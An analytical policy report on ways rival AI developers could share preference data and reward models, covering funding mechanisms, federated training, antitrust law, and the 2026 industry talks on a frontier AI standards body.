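| Public purchase | Taxpayers | Anyone | Everyone pays through taxes | Little or nothing | The French government's compar:IA |

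A donor can act without negotiating with anyone, which helps explain why so much public preference data comes from donors. ROOST, a non-profit founded in 2025 with support from companies including OpenAI and Google, helps donors distribute free safety software. In October 2025, OpenAI worked with ROOST to release gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that checks whether text breaks a written policy. A developer could use it as a judge in training, so it is a rare case of a leading company giving rivals something close to a reward model. But it was not built to rank acceptable answers by quality.

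The Frontier Model Forum is the closest existing example of a members' club. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, with no start-ups. In 2025 the members agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. They are not known to have exchanged preference data or reward models.

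Even a narrow exchange has been difficult. The forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that, because of competition law, members had been cautious about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it at all. Anthropic says it does share signs of distillation with other companies. Still, companies that hesitate to discuss a common threat are unlikely to start by exchanging training data.

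A neutral body avoids some of this difficulty because members don't have to show their data to one another. Its staff can remove duplicates, check labels and screen for dangerous content before any rival sees a record. MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for measuring how fast computers train and run AI models, already does similar work with tests. Its AILuminate benchmark measures how often chatbots respond unsafely to prompts about 12 kinds of hazard. MLCommons has published sample prompts but keeps the official ones hidden.

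A government institute could also hold a pool. AISI has shared testing software, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests companies' models. Neither is known to pass one developer's training data to another. A neutral holder would be an attractive target for thieves, because one break-in could expose every member's contribution.

Developers reveal the least under public purchase, because the government buys new data and they don't have to hand over anything. The government can also settle the licence before collection starts. If each judgement cost $20, a government could buy 500,000 of them with $10 million. With three people judging each comparison, that would cover about 167,000 comparisons, roughly four times as many as in HelpSteer3-Preference. Expert judgements would cost more, and the government would also have to pay for prompts and checking.

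Officials risk buying data that developers don't need. Few of the people who have requested the French data report training models on it. A government could reduce this risk by letting developers nominate subjects, buying data in small batches, and testing whether each batch improves several different models. The data trust that Chan and colleagues proposed would work similarly for safety data and would earn income by licensing its other material.

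### Training a reward model without pooling the data

Federated training would suit developers that want a common reward model but refuse to show anyone their comparisons. *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (2024) describes FedBis, a method designed for large numbers of ordinary users. With developers as participants, it would work as follows.

1. Every participant starts with the same small model, called a binary selector. It looks at two answers and picks the better one, which takes much less computing to learn than an ordinary reward model's scoring.
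2. As in MELLODDY, participants train on their own data, and a server combines their changes into an improved common version.
3. Once training ends, the selector labels new pairs of answers. A developer can use those labels to train its policy with DPO, without ever seeing the original comparisons.

In the last step, each member of a pool could use its own policy to generate the new pairs, so the labels would apply to the answers that member most needs to correct. The selector might still mislabel these pairs if the answers differed too much from those it was trained on.

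The paper identifies overoptimisation and differences between participants' preferences as problems. Suppose two developers contribute equal amounts of data, but one told its annotators to prefer blunt corrections and the other told them to prefer gentle ones. A selector that combined their preferences could end up indifferent between blunt and gentle answers, which neither developer wanted. AI developers could each keep part of the model private, as MELLODDY's companies did, or train separate selectors for groups with similar instructions.

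Combining changes in this way also requires every member to use the same starting model. A developer whose policy model is very different would then be using a judge from a different model family, which has given mixed results in RLHF. A member could also feed the finished selector thousands of pairs and infer what the others' annotators had preferred.

No group of competing AI developers appears to have published a trial of this approach, so MELLODDY is the best evidence on how rivals would fare. Its gains were small for the effort involved. Federated training makes most sense for data that members could never share directly, such as judgements of private conversations. It would probably be simpler for a developer to buy comparisons again if they are available under an open licence.

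### Matching grants

With a matching grant, a government or charity adds money whenever a developer pays for shared data. In the earlier example, a thousand comparisons cost $20,000 and were worth $6,000 to each of five developers, so no developer would buy them alone. If the funder added $1 for every $1 from a developer, the developer would have to pay $10,000 for data worth $6,000 to it, so it would still refuse. If the funder added $4 for every $1, the developer would pay $4,000 and gain $2,000.

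A four-to-one match would also lead the developer to stop buying when the group as a whole should, which is when another thousand comparisons are worth only $4,000 to the developer.

The example is simple because all five developers benefit equally. A real funder would not know how much each developer valued the data, and might set the match too high or too low. It could also pay for data that a developer had already planned to buy. Limiting the grant to newly collected data that the developer agrees to publish would help, although a developer could still present part of its existing budget as new spending. Each developer would also prefer that another developer pay the remaining $4,000.

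### Quadratic funding

Quadratic funding adjusts the match to the number of contributors. If *c* is what each contributor gives, a project receives

total funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

and the government pays the difference between that total and the contributions. Suppose five developers each give $100,000 to a dataset on correcting users' mistakes. Counting in units of $100,000, the total is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)², or 25 units. The project receives $2.5 million, of which the government pays $2 million. If one developer gives $500,000 to a dataset that nobody else wants, the total is $500,000 and the government pays nothing.

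The formula also gives small developers a lot of influence. Suppose four developers give $100,000 each and a larger one gives $900,000. In units of $100,000, the total is (√1 + √1 + √1 + √1 + √9)² = 49, or $4.9 million. An extra dollar from a small developer would add about $7 to the project, while an extra dollar from the large one would add about $2.33. This could keep the richest company from setting the whole agenda.

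*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes using this method for AI safety research in general. Developers would pay the government a fee for each large training run, based on the computing power used and experts' estimates of the chance of disaster. Some of the money would match developers' contributions to research projects. Preference data could qualify if it reduced the risks that determine the fee.

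Quadratic funding normally reflects only what the data is worth to contributors, not harm to the public. Linking the two parts of Trout's scheme addresses this weakness, because preventing that harm would lower the developer's fee. But the fee depends on experts being able to estimate the chance of events that have never happened, and Trout acknowledges that both parts need more testing.

Cheating is the main practical problem. In the example above, a developer that gave its $500,000 through five subsidiaries would raise the project's total from $500,000 to $2.5 million. Developers could also agree to support one another's projects just to collect the subsidy. Both should be easier to detect among a few well-known companies than among thousands of anonymous donors. The government would also need a spending limit, because the subsidy grows quickly as more contributors join.

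### Assurance contracts

An assurance contract binds the people who sign it only if enough others sign too. Crowdfunding websites often work this way. Each of the five developers for whom the $10 million dataset is worth $4 million could promise $2 million on condition that the other four did the same. If one refused, an outside organiser would return the others' money.

The threat to cancel is more believable from the organiser than from the developers themselves, because the contract obliges the organiser to refund the money. Four of the developers could still negotiate a new deal afterwards.

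The economist Alexander Tabarrok suggested that the organiser also pay each signer a bonus if the contract fails. With a bonus of $100,000, a developer that signs gains $2 million if the other four sign, and $100,000 if any of them refuses. A developer that refuses gets nothing in either case, as long as nobody arranges a replacement deal, so signing is the better choice whatever the others do. The organiser would risk at most $400,000, and would never have to pay it if the developers followed their interests.

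Developers could use the same rule for contributions of data. Each would deposit its comparisons with a neutral body, which would release them only after, say, four developers had made deposits of acceptable quality. No developer would then have to share its data before the others did. Without the quality check, developers could deposit only data they no longer needed.

### Why exchanging information can be illegal

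In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal regardless of the reasons for them, and the Justice Department can prosecute the people responsible. Courts judge most other cooperation under the "rule of reason", comparing the harm to competition with the benefits.

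Developers can break the law by exchanging information even if they never agree to fix a price. Suppose five developers that buy data together learn that each pays specialist annotators $50 an hour. Each now has less reason to offer $60, and the annotators may earn less than if the developers competed for them. Members could also infer which products a rival was planning from its purchase records. A pool should therefore have independent staff handle pay and orders, and members should remain free to collect their own data.

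Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. One of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited that case to question whether enforcers may excuse harm to competition because an agreement makes AI safer. A better argument for a data pool is that it lowers costs and helps smaller developers make better products, both of which benefit competition.

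### What the law allows

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act grew out of the 1984 law that helped SEMATECH. It requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. It also limits damages for companies that notify the government within 90 days of signing a written agreement. A successful private plaintiff can normally collect three times its losses, so $10 million of harm leads to $30 million in damages, but companies that have given notice pay only the $10 million. The protection covers only the activities in the notification, and it generally excludes exchanges of prices, costs and sales figures that the research doesn't need.

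Just Security's contributors say this process is seldom useful for AI security, because researchers need to exchange urgent warnings without first drafting a contract. This objection applies much less to a data pool, because its members would need a written contract anyway to settle licences, payments and privacy, and could file a notification at the same time.

The European Union bans anticompetitive agreements too, but a regulation that took effect in 2023 automatically exempts much joint research. Competitors qualify if their combined market share is no more than 25% and they meet certain conditions, including giving every participant full access to the final results. They may not fix prices, limit output or stop one another from doing unrelated research. A pool of small developers could probably qualify. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together might well exceed 25%, depending on how officials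 defined the market. Their pool could still be legal, but they would have to show that its benefits justified any harm to competition.

Publishing the results lowers the risk in both places, because a club of leading companies can't put other developers at a disadvantage by refusing them a dataset that is available to everyone. Publication also lets enforcers see what the companies have exchanged. This was one reason the SNP Consortium published its map. Publication would not excuse a side agreement about pay or product launches.

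### Why companies' lawyers are still nervous

The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024. They were working on a replacement in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Companies can ask either agency for its view of a particular plan, but Just Security reports that the answer often takes months. That is too slow for a warning about an attack, but a pool that takes a year to organise could wait that long.

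In July, the senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which would create a narrow exemption from competition law. Just Security's contributors helped develop the idea and support the bill, so they have an interest in presenting the current law as a serious barrier. There is a precedent for their view, though. In 2014 officials assured companies that they could share warnings about cyberattacks, but enough doubt remained that Congress passed an exemption the following year.

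The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would cover some preference data. It protects exchanges of "information or assistance" and defines assistance to include data, but the exchange must relate to a listed danger, such as weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure or AI that escapes human oversight. It would probably cover comparisons that teach a model to refuse to help make a biological weapon, but not those that make it more polite.

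Material that also serves other purposes would be a problem, because the bill requires companies to act only for security purposes, with at most an insubstantial exception. A general reward model would almost certainly fail that requirement, because its scores improve a product in many ways at once. Recipients must also have controls to limit other uses, and the companies would have to prove that they had met the conditions. The bill does not protect exchanges of price or cost information.

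Senators Banks and Schiff's bill suits shared tests better than shared preference data or reward models, because it covers evaluating and testing for the dangers it lists. In its endorsement, published in Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), Google welcomed the chance to work together on standards and benchmarks. None of the endorsements published there mentioned sharing preference data or reward models.

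The bill's prospects are poor. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured an exemption in the annual defence legislation earlier in the year. But in mid-September, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (Claims Journal, 2026) described the odds of any AI proposal passing before the end of the year as slim, and Congress does not appear to have passed this one since.

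### The talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. OpenAI said in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on this idea, according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026).

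On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had been discussing a standards body before the essay came out. On September 15, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the companies had been in contact for several weeks and said they didn't need an exemption from competition law to coordinate on safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said the company didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

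OpenAI's view is reasonable for common tests and for reporting accidents, which companies in other industries do together. It is much less secure for an agreement to slow down, because competitors that agree to limit output may be breaking the law outright. Most of the recent dispute has been about such agreements, but a data pool would help its members produce more. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, a lawyer's analysis, also concludes that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests.

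By late September, the plan had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. They had originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order lost support within the administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

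Reactions have been mixed. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for regulation and exemptions at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration dismissed the industry's request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). A senior American official was more open, saying enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them (Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

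In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked competition experts about agreements to slow AI development. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted official guidance, and one suggested that a standards organisation could work within existing law. One also warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition.

The authority does not appear to have launched by early December. Other promises have progressed faster. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Transluce's six weeks inside OpenAI look like a first step.

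*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) reports that the authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, work out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. The companies had not decided whether the authority would run tests itself or how it would divide that work with CAISI.

None of these tasks involves sharing preference data or reward models. The authority could still keep hidden tests, since it would need to work with several competing developers. It looks less suitable to host a data pool, because its membership rules are unsettled and the companies don't expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or many developers of open models. Smaller developers of open models are among those who would gain most from shared data, and they would have good reason to want a say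 in any body that controlled it.
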